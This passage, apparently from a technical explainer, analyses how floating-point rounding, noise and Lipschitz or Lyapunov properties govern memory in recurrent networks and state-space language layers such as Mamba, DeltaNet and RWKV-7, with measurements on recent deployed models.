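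The size of u depends on the number format. A 32-bit float has 24 significant binary digits. Neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 2^−23 apart, so rounding to the nearest one moves a value by at most 2^−24, or about 0.00000006. The 16-bit format bfloat16 covers almost the same range with only 8 significant digits, so u is 2^−8, or about 0.004. For states of this size, the bounds after 100 steps are:

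| L | Multiple of u | 32-bit float | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 × 10^−7 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 63 | 4 × 10^−6 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 100 | 6 × 10^−6 | 0.39 |
| 1.1 | 137,796 | 0.008 | 538 |

The last row applies to a state that stays near 1 while differences expand, as in a chaotic network. An error bound of 538 is too large to be useful for such a state. The relative error is smaller if the state also grows. Under s_t = 1.1 s_(t−1), each rounding changes the state by at most a fraction u of its current size, so after 100 steps in bfloat16 the state is at most about 48% off, although it has grown nearly 14,000-fold.

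These are worst cases, in which every error has the same direction. Independent errors with mean zero partly cancel, so at L = 1 their total grows only like √T. But rounding to the nearest representable number is deterministic, and when a state changes slowly, the same error can repeat at every step.

### Changes too small to store

Multiplying a bfloat16 state by 0.999 and rounding the result leaves the state unchanged, because a change of 0.1% is always less than half the gap to the next bfloat16 number. For example, a state of 1 becomes 0.999, which rounds back to 1 because the next number below 1 is about 0.996. Without rounding, this update has L = 0.999 and would reduce a state of 1 to 0.37 after 1,000 steps.

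When rounding stops a state from decaying, it also erases small inputs, so the state is not a better memory. Take the update s_t = 0.999 s_(t−1) + 0.001, computed exactly and then rounded to bfloat16 at each step. Without rounding, every run approaches 1. With rounding, a run that starts at 0 climbs to 0.25 and stops, because the next change would be 0.00075, which is less than 0.00098, half the gap to the next bfloat16 number. A run that starts at 2 never moves. The final state therefore depends on the starting state, even though the exact update is a contraction.

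The error bound allows each rounded run to end up as far as u/(1 − L) from the exact one, so two rounded runs can stay up to 2u/(1 − L) apart. For L = 0.999, that distance is about 7.8 in bfloat16 but only about 0.0001 in 32-bit arithmetic.

In *Lost in Rounding*, Weng, Chen and Liu (2026) simulated a bfloat16 state decaying at a range of rates. At rates up to about 0.002 per step, the state did not decay. At 0.003, it decayed at 17% of the correct speed, and at 0.004 it decayed 39% too fast. Above about 0.008, the error was small.

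Rounding also affects isometric updates. The update s_t = s_(t−1) + 1 should count its steps indefinitely, but in bfloat16 it stops at 256. The next number bfloat16 can represent is 258, and 257 lies exactly halfway between them. The usual rule rounds such ties to the number whose last significant bit is 0, which here is 256. A 32-bit floating-point counter stops at 16,777,216 for the same reason.

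Stochastic rounding restores slow changes on average. It chooses at random between the two neighbouring values, rather than always taking the nearer one, with probabilities that make the expected result equal to the exact one. The value 0.999 lies about 26% of the way from 1 down to 0.996, so the state drops to 0.996 with probability 0.26 and otherwise stays at 1. Because the expected result is exact at every step, the expected state after T steps is 0.999^T. After 1,000 steps, the state has a mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of about 0.02. The rounding errors no longer share a direction, but they remain, so two runs with independent random choices do not converge completely.

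### An expanding state keeps its beginning

In exact arithmetic, the update s_t = 2 s_(t−1) + x_t appends each input of 0 or 1 to the state as a new last binary digit. If the state starts at 1, that leading 1 marks where the record of inputs begins.

A 32-bit float has room for the leading 1 and 23 inputs. The 24th input would need a 25th digit. If that input is 1, the exact result is halfway between two neighbouring floats, and rounding either drops the input or carries into earlier digits, so that a record ending in 01 ends in 10 instead. From the 25th input on, neighbouring floats are at least 4 apart, so adding 1 has no effect. The state therefore keeps roughly the first 23 inputs and none of the later ones. The contractive halving update keeps its newest inputs.

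The state doubles at every step and exceeds the largest 32-bit float by step 128. The computer then replaces it with infinity. Since 2·∞ + x = ∞, every later state is also infinite, and the record of the first inputs is lost.

The next table compares three formats. FP16, the other common 16-bit format, has more significant digits than bfloat16, but its largest value is only 65,504.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Decay per step that always rounds away | First inputs kept by doubling | Overflow under doubling |
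|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 24 | Below 0.00000003 | 23 | Step 128 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | Below 0.002 | 7 | Step 128 |
| FP16 | 11 | Below 0.00024 | 10 | Step 16 |

Slower expansion only delays overflow. At L = 1.1, overflow takes roughly 930 steps in a 32-bit float and about 116 in FP16.

### When the Lipschitz bound fails

Rounding is a step function, so two very close values on either side of the midpoint between adjacent floating-point numbers end up a whole gap apart. This conflicts with Zhou's assumption that any model in floating-point arithmetic satisfies a Lipschitz condition, with an L that depends on the weights and nonlinearities.

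If s_t = 0.9 s_(t−1) + x_t is computed in bfloat16 with an input of 99.352, the neighbouring states 1 and 0.99609375 give about 100.252 and 100.248 before rounding. Bfloat16 numbers near 100 are 0.5 apart, so the first result rounds to 100.5 and the second to 100. The exact update has L = 0.9, but the rounded update makes the difference between these two states 128 times larger.

A finite set of states always has some finite Lipschitz constant, so Zhou's condition holds in that sense. The constant may just be far larger than the one calculated from the weights. A more useful bound for the rounded update F̂ is

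‖F̂(s, x) − F̂(s′, x)‖ ≤ L ‖s − s′‖ + 2u,

where u is the largest rounding error at the two results. It shows that rounding matters little while differences are large compared with u, but can dominate once they are small.

Rounding also forces every run under a constant input to end in a cycle, which may be a single fixed point. The update is a fixed function on a finite set of N states, so some state must recur within N steps. Each state always has the same successor, so the sequence repeats from there.

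An exact chaotic run never repeats, but with deterministic rounding it eventually must, so its long-run behavior can be quite different. In an extreme case, the doubling map started from any 32-bit floating-point number between 0.5 and 1 reaches exactly 0 within 24 steps and stays there. Other cycles can take far too long to observe, since a state with 64 components of 16 bits each has 2^1,024 possible values. Stochastic rounding can break a cycle because the same state can then have different successors.

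### What finite precision lets a network compute

A network with a finite set of states is a finite automaton. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that any finite automaton can also be built as a simple recurrent network. The construction uses one unit for each pair of state and input symbol. A machine that tracks whether the number of 1s is odd has two states and two symbols, so it needs four units.

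An automaton with millions of states can still do more than one with a few. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, asked which networks can count when precision is finite and each input gets a fixed amount of computation. An LSTM can count by holding its forget gate at 1 and adding 1 to a cell or subtracting 1 from it. Rounding helps, because in 32-bit arithmetic the sigmoid of 18 is exactly 1. A tanh network or a GRU keeps its state between −1 and 1, so larger counts require finer distinctions between state values. Weiss and colleagues call the LSTM's counting unbounded, though a 32-bit counter that moves in steps of 1 stops at about 16.8 million.

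"On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition" (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) reports experiments on networks trained to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to n = 256. Beyond that it accepted strings with one b too many, because its gates were not fully saturated and small errors accumulated. The GRU made the same mistake from n = 39 on, which is within the training range.

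Weiss and colleagues also estimate that a 32-bit float can hold roughly 15 zeros in the base-four construction, which stores a stack of bits in a single number.

### Noise that can reach any state

Random noise can be more destructive than rounding. Maass and Orponen proved in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that even arbitrarily small noise reduces discrete-time analog systems to the power of finite automata. Maass and Sontag (1999) showed in *Analog Neural Nets with Gaussian or Other Common Noise Distributions Cannot Recognize Arbitrary Regular Languages* that Gaussian noise imposes a much stricter limit. A network with such noise cannot reliably detect whether its input began with a 0, which a three-state automaton can do.

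*A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* proves a bound on how much early inputs can affect a network with Gaussian noise. The noise can move the state anywhere, so there is a constant c > 0 such that at each step, from any old state and under any input, the new state is drawn with probability at least c from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the old state. A state drawn from this distribution keeps no information about earlier inputs. If two runs read different beginnings and then the same r symbols, their acceptance probabilities therefore differ by at most (1 − c)^r.

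If the network has to be right 90% of the time, its probability of accepting must be at least 0.9 for strings that begin with 0 and at most 0.1 for the others, a difference of 0.8. With c = 0.001, the bound falls below 0.8 after about 223 common symbols, making the task impossible from then on. For long inputs, such a network can use only a fixed number of the most recent symbols, like a contractive network with an output of limited precision. Here the contraction is in the state probabilities and occurs for any value of L.

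The constant c can be extremely small. For example, flipping the bit in the one-unit tanh latch in a single step takes an input of about −1.92, which is 9.6 standard deviations if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The bit is somewhat more likely to flip through several smaller inputs in a row, but it should still outlast any practical run.

The theorem also does not apply to noise that stays within a small enough limit. Maass and Sontag note that networks with such noise can recognise every language that a finite automaton can. Rounding is noise of this kind, since even stochastic rounding never moves a value by more than the gap between adjacent representable numbers. An attractor that pulls the state back strongly enough removes the error at each step, so a latch can hold its bit in bfloat16 indefinitely. In values without an attractor, such as a running sum, rounding errors can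 accumulate.

### Mamba under reduced precision

Mamba's original developers trained it in 32-bit arithmetic and cautioned against lower precision. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, examined whether its recurrence amplifies small numerical differences. A Mamba layer multiplies each component of the state by exp(ΔA), where Δ is a step size computed from the input. Δ is never negative and A is never positive, so this factor never exceeds 1. A product of such factors cannot grow, so the largest Lyapunov exponent is at most zero.

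This rules out exponential growth of differences within the layer's state. It still allows the errors to add up to Tu when the factors are close to 1, and it allows decay to stall, because a frozen state does not amplify differences.

Halloran and colleagues then measured how lowering precision changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They compared Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same text.

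| Average change in accuracy (percentage points) | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| FP16, no further training | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| bfloat16, no further training | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| FP16, after fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| bfloat16, after fine-tuning | 0.18 | 0.28 |

These 2024 results suggest that Mamba tolerates reduced precision about as well as a Transformer, but they are weak evidence about long runs because the fine-tuning sequences had at most 512 tokens and multiple-choice answers are short. Reports from 2026 describe a problem in models that generate tens of thousands of tokens, and these tests were too short to reveal it.

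### How deployed models store their state

To generate a token, a model reads its recurrent state from memory, updates it and writes it back. Storing the state in 16 bits instead of 32 halves this traffic, but it also rounds the state at every token. In *Nemotron 3 Super*, Nvidia reports storing the state in FP16 while still computing each update in 32 bits. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, hardly changed, but the average answer grew 37%, from 21,769 tokens to 29,812.

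Nvidia attributed this to rounding errors that were repeatedly in the same direction. Stochastic rounding brought the average back to 21,392 tokens, and Nvidia adopted it with FP16 for the released model. The random numbers must be good enough, though, because with a generator that needed less computation, the answers were still 11% longer than with a 32-bit state.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports the same choice for a model with 550 billion parameters. In that model, a 32-bit recurrent state uses more memory than the attention layers' 8-bit cache for texts of up to 64,000 tokens. Nvidia also tried 8-bit states on the smaller Super model. The table shows how much longer the answers became on average across nine benchmarks.

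| Stored state | Nearest, every step | Stochastic, every step | Nearest, every 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 10.0% | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| 8-bit integers with shared scales | 9.9% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| 8-bit floats with shared scales | 25.2% | 3.1% | 3.7% |

In the last column, the model stores its state only every eighth step and recomputes the steps in between from saved inputs. The state is therefore rounded less often, and slow decay can accumulate between roundings. Eight steps at a decay factor of 0.999 multiply the state by about 0.992, a large enough change to remain after rounding to bfloat16.

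*ReplaySSM* (2026) goes further by keeping rounding out of the recurrence. The model carries its memory forward in a high-precision copy of the state and reads a low-precision copy only to compute outputs, so a rounding error affects an output but not the next state. The runtime that Nvidia released with *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) still uses FP16 with stochastic rounding.

Weng and colleagues tested bfloat16 on six open models that combine recurrent layers with attention, using 590 competition mathematics problems and a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The lengths below are relative to those with a 32-bit state.

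| Model | Length, nearest | Length, stochastic | Accuracy, 32-bit | Accuracy, nearest | Accuracy, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 1.20 | 0.99 | 89.3% | 88.8% | 89.7% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 1.08 | 1.05 | 92.5% | 87.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 1.03 | 85.6% | 70.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1.07 | 1.00 | 95.9% | 94.6% | 96.1% |
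| Falcon-H1R-7B | 1.01 | – | 92.9% | 93.4% | – |

Stochastic rounding uses the same 16 bits and succeeds in most of these models, which suggests that the cause is biased rounding more than a shortage of digits. The lower accuracy came mainly from answers that reached the token limit. When Weng and colleagues raised the limit to 128,000 tokens for the Qwen3.5-9B problems that had reached it, the gap in overall accuracy shrank from 14.7 points to 6.9. With bfloat16 and rounding to nearest, 93 answers still did not finish, and 79 of them were repeating the same text exactly. The finite-state argument does not explain these loops, because the attention layers' memory grows with the text and the model's output is partly random.

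Stalled decay explains only part of the effect. In Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, Weng and colleagues sorted the independently decaying parts of the state, called heads, by decay rate. Stochastic rounding on the quarter of heads that decay by about 0.1% to 0.8% per step removed the whole increase in length. Using it only on the slowest eighth made no detectable difference, although those heads should freeze most completely. In Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, the effect appeared to be spread over heads of all speeds. These experiments measured length and accuracy but not how well the models recalled early inputs.

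The precision of the state may depend on the software that runs the model. If a Qwen3.5 configuration does not specify this precision, vLLM 0.33 uses the precision of the model's weights, usually bfloat16, while SGLang 0.5.21 uses 32 bits.

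## How can one tell which regime a trained network is in?

L is easy to calculate for a layer that multiplies its state by one fixed matrix. A trained nonlinear network is harder to classify, because the largest stretch may occur at a state that the network never visits. Even an exact value of L can mislead, since memory depends on many steps in a row.

### Growth that does not last

Let the update multiply the state by the matrix A with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). The norm of A is about 5.16, so the update is expansive. After n steps the product is

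A^n = the matrix with rows (0.9^n, 5n · 0.9^(n−1)) and (0, 0.9^n).

The factor n makes the upper right entry grow at first, but the power of 0.9 eventually outweighs it. The entry peaks at about 19.4 at steps 9 and 10, drops below 1 at step 55 and is about 0.015 at step 100. The bound L^100 is about 10^71.

This transient growth occurs because A adds five times the second number to the first at every step, while both numbers decay. Its size depends on the units. If we measure the second number in units 50 times smaller, so that a value of 1 becomes 50, the same update has the matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.9), whose norm is about 0.951. The update is therefore contractive when distance is measured in the new units, although it is expansive in the old ones. Converting to the new units and back adds a factor of at most 50, so after n steps a difference is at most 50 · 0.951^n times its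 original Euclidean length.

When the update is given by a single matrix, it is contractive under some measure of distance exactly when every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value. So whether differences eventually vanish doesn't depend on how distance is measured, although the Lipschitz constant L does.

The choice of distance matters for real networks too. Miller and Hardt prove that their constrained LSTM shrinks the largest difference in any single component at every step. The Euclidean distance can still grow at first, because with n components it can be up to √n times the largest difference. An LSTM with 1,024 units has a state with 2,048 components. If the largest difference is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, the Euclidean distance is certain to be below its starting value only after 37 steps.

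### Switching between matrices

Eigenvalues no longer determine the regime when the input selects the matrix. Let P map (x, y) to (2y, 0), and let R map (x, y) to (0, 2x). Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice in a row erases both numbers.

If the two updates alternate, however, one number moves back and forth and doubles at each step. After 20 steps, a difference in that number has grown about a millionfold. No single measure of distance can make both updates contractive, because differences could then not grow under any order of updates. The highest growth rate that any order can produce is the joint spectral radius of the set of matrices, which is 2 per step here.

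If a coin flip chooses the matrix at each step, a difference survives 20 steps only if the matrices alternate perfectly, which has a probability of about one in 500,000. The same weights can therefore amplify or erase the effect of early inputs, depending on the input sequence.

### The Lyapunov exponent

The Lyapunov exponent avoids both problems by measuring the whole product of Jacobians along an actual run. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, define the largest exponent as

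λ = lim (1/T) log ‖J_T J_(T−1) … J_1‖,

where T goes to infinity. A small difference in a typical direction then changes roughly like e^(λT). Changing the units multiplies the norm by a bounded factor, which disappears once we take the logarithm and divide by T.

In practice T is finite, and stopping too early can give the wrong sign. For the matrix A, the exponent is log 0.9, or about −0.105, but the average over a short run is very different:

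| Steps | Norm of the product | Average logarithmic growth per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.16 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 19.4 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.015 | −0.04 |
| 1,000 | 10^−42 | −0.097 |

Gonzalez and colleagues allow for such deviations by assuming that the norm of a product of k Jacobians lies between b e^(λk) and a e^(λk), where a is at least 1 and b is at most 1. The constant a limits transient growth. In the example, the rescaling gave a = 50 with a decay factor of 0.951 per step.

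A finite-time exponent also depends on where the run starts. For example, the latch s_t = tanh(2 s_(t−1)) has an exponent of 0.69 for a run that starts exactly at zero and −1.8 for a run at an attractor. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses this dependence to map how strongly the network separates nearby runs, calculating finite-time exponents over a grid of starting states in a plane around an unstable fixed point.

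### Computing the whole spectrum

A state of N numbers has N exponents, because differences in different directions can grow at different rates. The standard algorithm finds them by following N small differences, multiplying each by the Jacobians and repeatedly making them perpendicular again. Without that last step, nearly all of them would turn towards the direction of fastest growth and soon be too close together for a computer to distinguish.

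The algorithm starts with a matrix Q whose N columns are orthonormal. At each step it updates the state, computes the Jacobian J, and factors the product JQ as Q′R, where Q′ also has orthonormal columns and R is upper triangular with positive diagonal entries. Q′ replaces Q for the next step. The i-th diagonal entry of R is the stretch in the i-th direction, and the average of its logarithm over many steps is the i-th exponent. The sum of all N exponents is the average of log |det J|, the rate at which volumes change.

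Engelken and colleagues point out that the entries of R above the diagonal describe shearing. The algorithm leaves these entries out of the average, so it can miss transient growth entirely. If Q starts as the identity, R equals A at every step because A is already triangular. The algorithm then returns −0.105 for both exponents after one step, even though some differences are about to grow nineteenfold.

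Vogt (2023), in *Interpretation and Optimization of Recurrent Neural Network Performance Through Lyapunov Exponents Methodology*, applies the algorithm to trained networks and averages the results over 10 input sequences of 100 steps each. A warm-up period before the averaging starts lets the state settle into its usual range and the columns of Q converge to their directions. Without it, Vogt's estimates changed a lot in the early steps. Since the factorisation takes the most computation, one can factorise only every few steps. Rounding error then distorts the most negative exponents, but the upper half of Vogt's spectrum was nearly unchanged.

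To find only the largest exponent, it is enough to follow one vector and rescale it to length 1 after every step. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) tests such an estimator on the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection with three variables, before applying it to a trained Transformer. It reports an estimate of 0.9046 for the Lorenz system, compared with 0.906 in the literature. When the Transformer ran on its own predictions, its exponent had the same sign as the true one at all ten parameter settings, with errors of up to a few tenths.

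### How to read the exponents

If the state stays bounded, a positive largest exponent indicates chaos. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) interprets a negative exponent as convergence to a stable fixed point or cycle, whereas Vogt associates cycles with an exponent of zero. Both can be right. If a discrete-time network repeats a few states exactly, small differences shrink and the exponent is negative. In a continuous-time network that oscillates without input, a small shift along the cycle neither grows nor shrinks, so the exponent is zero. Engelken and colleagues found such an exponent after training a chaotic network to produce a sine wave.

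When the input keeps changing, a negative exponent means that runs from nearby states converge to the same path, which the input determines. That path need not be a fixed point or a cycle. A measured exponent depends on both the network and the kind of input it receives. In Engelken and colleagues' random networks, stronger fluctuating input steadily lowered the largest exponent.

The most serious limitation of exponents for studying memory is that, like gradients, they describe only very small differences. The latch holds its bit indefinitely even though its exponent at either attractor is −1.8. Engelken and colleagues warn that larger differences may not shrink even when tiny ones do, and report that trained networks often have several stable states.

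A test for memory should therefore also compare runs that start from distant states, or that receive different early inputs, and then receive the same later inputs. Andrieu and colleagues did this by starting two copies of a GRU from different states. Such a test can still miss an attractor that none of the chosen runs reaches.

### LSTMs with and without text

Laurent and von Brecht showed in *A recurrent neural network without chaos* (2016) that a trained network's regime can depend on its input. They trained an LSTM with 228 units on Penn Treebank, set all inputs to zero and started two runs from states whose components differed by at most 10^−7. The runs agreed at first and then diverged strongly, and neither settled into a repeating pattern. When they fed the same network real text, two runs that started far apart converged after about 70 steps.

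The plot shows only one component of the state, so traces that fade more slowly could have remained in others. Still, the network was chaotic under an input that it does not normally receive, but under the input it was trained on, its state stopped depending on where it started. Measuring a language model without text can therefore misidentify its regime.

Laurent and von Brecht also designed a simpler gated network whose state always decays to zero without input. On Penn Treebank it reached a perplexity of 106.3, compared with 105.1 for an LSTM of the same size, so chaos without input cannot explain why LSTMs do well on this task.

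Some trained LSTMs are not chaotic without input. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020), in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, trained an LSTM and a plain recurrent network on the text of *Anna Karenina* and ran each from thousands of starting points. Without input, every run settled at a fixed point. When each network took its own most probable word as its next input, every run ended in a cycle. The LSTM's average cycle was 3 words long before training and 4,018 after 40 passes through the data.

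Vakilipourtakalou and Mou also reproduced the earlier chaos using particular weights, with help from the researchers who had reported it. The disagreement is therefore about how often trained weights produce chaos, not whether an LSTM can be chaotic. We cannot infer from either behaviour how the networks respond to text someone else wrote.

### Searching for the worst pair of states

Miller and Hardt's test of 2019 looks for the largest stretch that occurs with inputs from the data. It takes an input from the training set, such as the learned vector for a word, and chooses two states h and h′ at random. It then uses gradient ascent to adjust both states so as to increase

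‖F(h, x) − F(h′, x)‖ / ‖h − h′‖.

The search takes 1,000 steps and starts from 20 random pairs. The largest ratio found is an estimate of L. Gradient ascent can miss the pair with the largest ratio, so the true value may be higher. An estimate below 1 is therefore evidence of contraction but not proof.

When the test was applied to many updates in a row, an LSTM trained on characters became contractive at about 80 steps and one trained on words at about 100. The networks could still retain some information from inputs further back than that. For example, if each block of 80 steps multiplied differences by 0.99, half of a difference could remain after about 5,500 steps. The truncation lemma applies to such blocks, but the window it gives can be much longer than one block.

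Two other measurements suggest that the networks' memory was short. Miller and Hardt computed the gradient of the loss with respect to inputs at various distances in the past, averaged over the training set. It vanished at moderate distances for both RNNs and LSTMs, though more slowly for LSTMs. They also limited the networks to their most recent inputs. Performance improved as the limit rose, but soon levelled off.

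Training may explain part of this result. The backward pass for the word model covered only 35 steps, so training did little to directly reward keeping information for longer. The test shows that these trained networks contracted on text, but not that all good language models must.

### Do the exponents predict performance?

Vogt trained 60 LSTMs with 512 units to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, varying the learning rate and the dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Networks whose largest exponent was closer to zero had lower loss, though the benefit flattened above about −0.5. Vogt suggests that slower contraction lets gradients reach further back, but adds that this remains to be verified.

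An exponent of −0.5 would leave less than 1% of a small difference after ten characters. These values probably understate the LSTM's memory, because Vogt's Jacobian covers only the output vector h, not the cell vector c. Suppose the forget gate is fixed at 1 and neither the gates nor the new content depend on h. Then the derivative of the new h with respect to the old h is zero and the exponent is minus infinity, even though the cell keeps its contents forever. Classifying the full update requires including both vectors in the state.

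On a second task, predicting human movement from motion-capture data, networks with a higher mean across all the exponents tended to have lower loss. *Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance* (2022) concludes that the useful features of a spectrum depend on the task and are hard to identify in advance.

Vogt also compared 315 networks that classified handwritten digits read as a sequence. Their recurrent weights were nearly antisymmetric, which makes each update close to a rotation. The better networks tended to have a lower largest exponent, the reverse of the result for text. Vogt then trained two tiny networks to predict the loss. The one given the Lyapunov spectrum did better than the one given the eigenvalues of a single Jacobian, which fits the earlier examples where eigenvalues failed to describe a product.

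The training method also affects the spectrum. Engelken and colleagues trained networks of 500 units to answer an input pulse with an oscillation of changing frequency. They compared backpropagation through time with FORCE, which adds a simple correction to the recurrent weights, and full-FORCE, which adjusts all of them to match a target for every unit. The largest exponent was most negative with full-FORCE, so small disturbances faded fastest in those networks. This helps produce a reliable output, but it would be a drawback if the disturbance were an input the network had to remember.

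### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Many recent measurements concern networks that are recurrent in depth, which apply the same layer repeatedly to the same input. Their exponents describe growth per pass through the layer, not per word of text. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports a largest exponent of 0.196 ± 0.016 for one such language model with 96 million parameters. At this rate, a small difference doubles about every 3.5 passes. Despite this mild chaos, the model reached a validation loss of 5.67, close to the 5.58 of a somewhat larger GPT-2 trained on the same small dataset.

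*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) reports the eight largest exponents of recurrent-depth models with 256 state components. The spread among these exponents predicted fairly well which models extrapolated beyond their training, with an AUC (the probability of ranking a randomly chosen extrapolating model above one that does not extrapolate) of 0.846. The magnitude of the largest exponent alone had an AUC of 0.390, worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so the strongest contraction was not associated with the best extrapolation.

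The eight largest of 256 Lyapunov exponents may be too few to estimate the dimension of an attractor. One can estimate it by adding exponents, from the largest down, until the sum turns negative. If the sum is still positive after eight, the estimate stops at eight, although the true dimension may be much larger.

Farid measured finite-time exponents for the layers of the Pythia Transformers at different stages of training. Training made each layer stretch differences more but also made the most stretched directions of neighbouring layers line up less. The product of the individual norms therefore overstates how much the layers together stretch a difference, as it did for the matrix A.

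The sign of the exponent also helps to explain why DEER, which corrects guesses for all the states in parallel, is slow for chaotic networks. Gonzalez and colleagues calculate the smallest mismatch between the guesses and the update that a small error in the guesses can cause, relative to the size of the error. For 1,000 steps with a = b = 1, this ratio is at least 0.095 if λ = −0.1, but at most about 4 × 10^−44 if λ = 0.1. A wrong sequence of states in a chaotic network can therefore satisfy the update almost perfectly, so the algorithm has very little mismatch to correct.

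*Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) recommends choosing a parameterisation that keeps the largest Lyapunov exponent negative throughout training. Some architectures make it unnecessary to measure the exponent's sign. Halloran and colleagues proved that Mamba's largest exponent is never positive, but their proof does not show how close to zero it is on real text, which depends on the decay rates learned in training.

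## Which regime do current recurrent language models use?

Nearly all recurrent layers in current language models are nonexpansive by construction. The input determines how much of the old state a layer keeps at each step, but the layer's formula prevents the difference between any two states from growing. RWKV-7 is an exception because its formula allows some differences to grow.

All of these layers are linear in the state, apart from an added input term:

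S_t = A_t S_(t−1) + (a term that depends only on the inputs).

The norm of A_t is the largest stretch at step t, and L is its supremum over all inputs.

In the table, R is a rotation, k_t is a key of length 1, and β_t is a number the layer computes from the input. The gates α_t lie between 0 and 1. In RWKV-7, e_t is a vector of erasing strengths, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

| Layer | Matrix A_t | Largest stretch at step t |
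|---|---|---|
| RetNet | γR, the same at every step | γ, below 1 |
| Mamba | diag(α_t) | Largest gate, below 1 |
| Mamba-2 | α_t I | α_t, below 1 |
| Mamba-3 | α_t R_t | α_t, below 1 |
| Gated linear attention | diag(α_t) | Largest gate, below 1 |
| DeltaNet | I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ | 1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) | α_t, at most 1 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) diag(α_t) | At most the largest gate |
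| RWKV-7 | diag(α_t) − k_t (e_t ⊙ k_t)ᵀ | Can exceed 1 |

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the Mamba updates and describes RetNet's constant decay and rotation. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) gives the updates of gated linear attention and DeltaNet, and *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the last three. The Mamba-3 update also adds a share of the previous input, but this share is the same in both runs, so it does not affect L.

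RetNet contracts at a fixed rate. In the other gated layers, every gate may be below 1, but the Lipschitz constant L can still equal 1 if the gates can get arbitrarily close to 1.

These constants apply to one layer at a time. In a stack, the second layer takes the first layer's output as input, so two runs on the same text that start from different states give the second layer different inputs. Suppose each layer multiplies a one-number state by 0.9, and the second also takes the first's output as input. Their joint update can then have the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), which is the earlier example of growth that does not last.

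### How RWKV-7 can expand

Siems and colleagues note that RWKV-7 allows expansive updates by default. For example, gates of 1, the key (0.5, 0.87) and erasing strengths (1, 0) give a matrix A_t with rows (0.75, 0) and (−0.43, 1). Its eigenvalues are 0.75 and 1, but it lengthens some differences between states by 15%.

Growth can also build up over many steps. Suppose the next input swaps the two entries of the key and the two erasing strengths, and the two inputs alternate from then on. Each pair of steps then multiplies one difference by about 1.23, so it grows more than 30,000-fold in 100 steps. The formula permits this growth, but a trained model need not produce such a sequence of keys and strengths.

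### Which released models use these layers

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models use Mamba-2. Siems and colleagues report that several recent language models, including one from the Qwen team, use Gated DeltaNet. They list models from Moonshot, Z.ai, Upstage and inclusionAI as using Kimi Delta Attention. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of one million tokens.

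According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Mamba-3 is also used in a released model, Olala v1.0 Mini (November 2026), which has 29 Mamba-3 layers and 7 attention layers. The gallery lists 23 released models that combine attention with DeltaNet, Kimi Delta or similar layers.

### The delta rule

Before DeltaNet writes a value v under a key k, it looks up the value that the state already holds there. It then moves this stored value a fraction β of the way towards v:

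S_t = S_(t−1) − β k (S_(t−1)ᵀ k − v)ᵀ = (I − β k kᵀ) S_(t−1) + β k vᵀ.

To find the norm of I − β k kᵀ, apply it to the key and to a vector u perpendicular to the key. Since kᵀk = 1 and kᵀu = 0,

(I − β k kᵀ) k = (1 − β) k and (I − β k kᵀ) u = u.

The matrix therefore has eigenvalue 1 − β in one direction and 1 in every direction orthogonal to it. Because the matrix is symmetric, its norm is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. If the state has at least two key dimensions, the norm is exactly 1 for any β from 0 to 2.

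With β = 0 the update leaves the old state unchanged, with β = 1 it erases everything stored along the key, and with β = 2 it reverses the sign of that part. For the key (0, 1), β = 1 gives the projection diag(1, 0) and β = 2 gives the isometric update diag(1, −1).

The factor along the key is 1 − β‖k‖², so it also depends on the key's length. With β = 1 and a key of length 2, the factor is −3, and ten writes under the same key would multiply an earlier difference by 59,049. Scaling keys to length 1 prevents this growth.

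The delta rule also reduces interference. In the earlier linear-attention example, the state held 5 under (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1), and adding 10 under (0.6, 0.8) changed the first two lookups to 11 and 15. Before that write, the third key already returned 8.6, so the delta rule with β = 1 adds only the missing 1.4. The third lookup then returns exactly 10, and the first two return 5.84 and 8.12.

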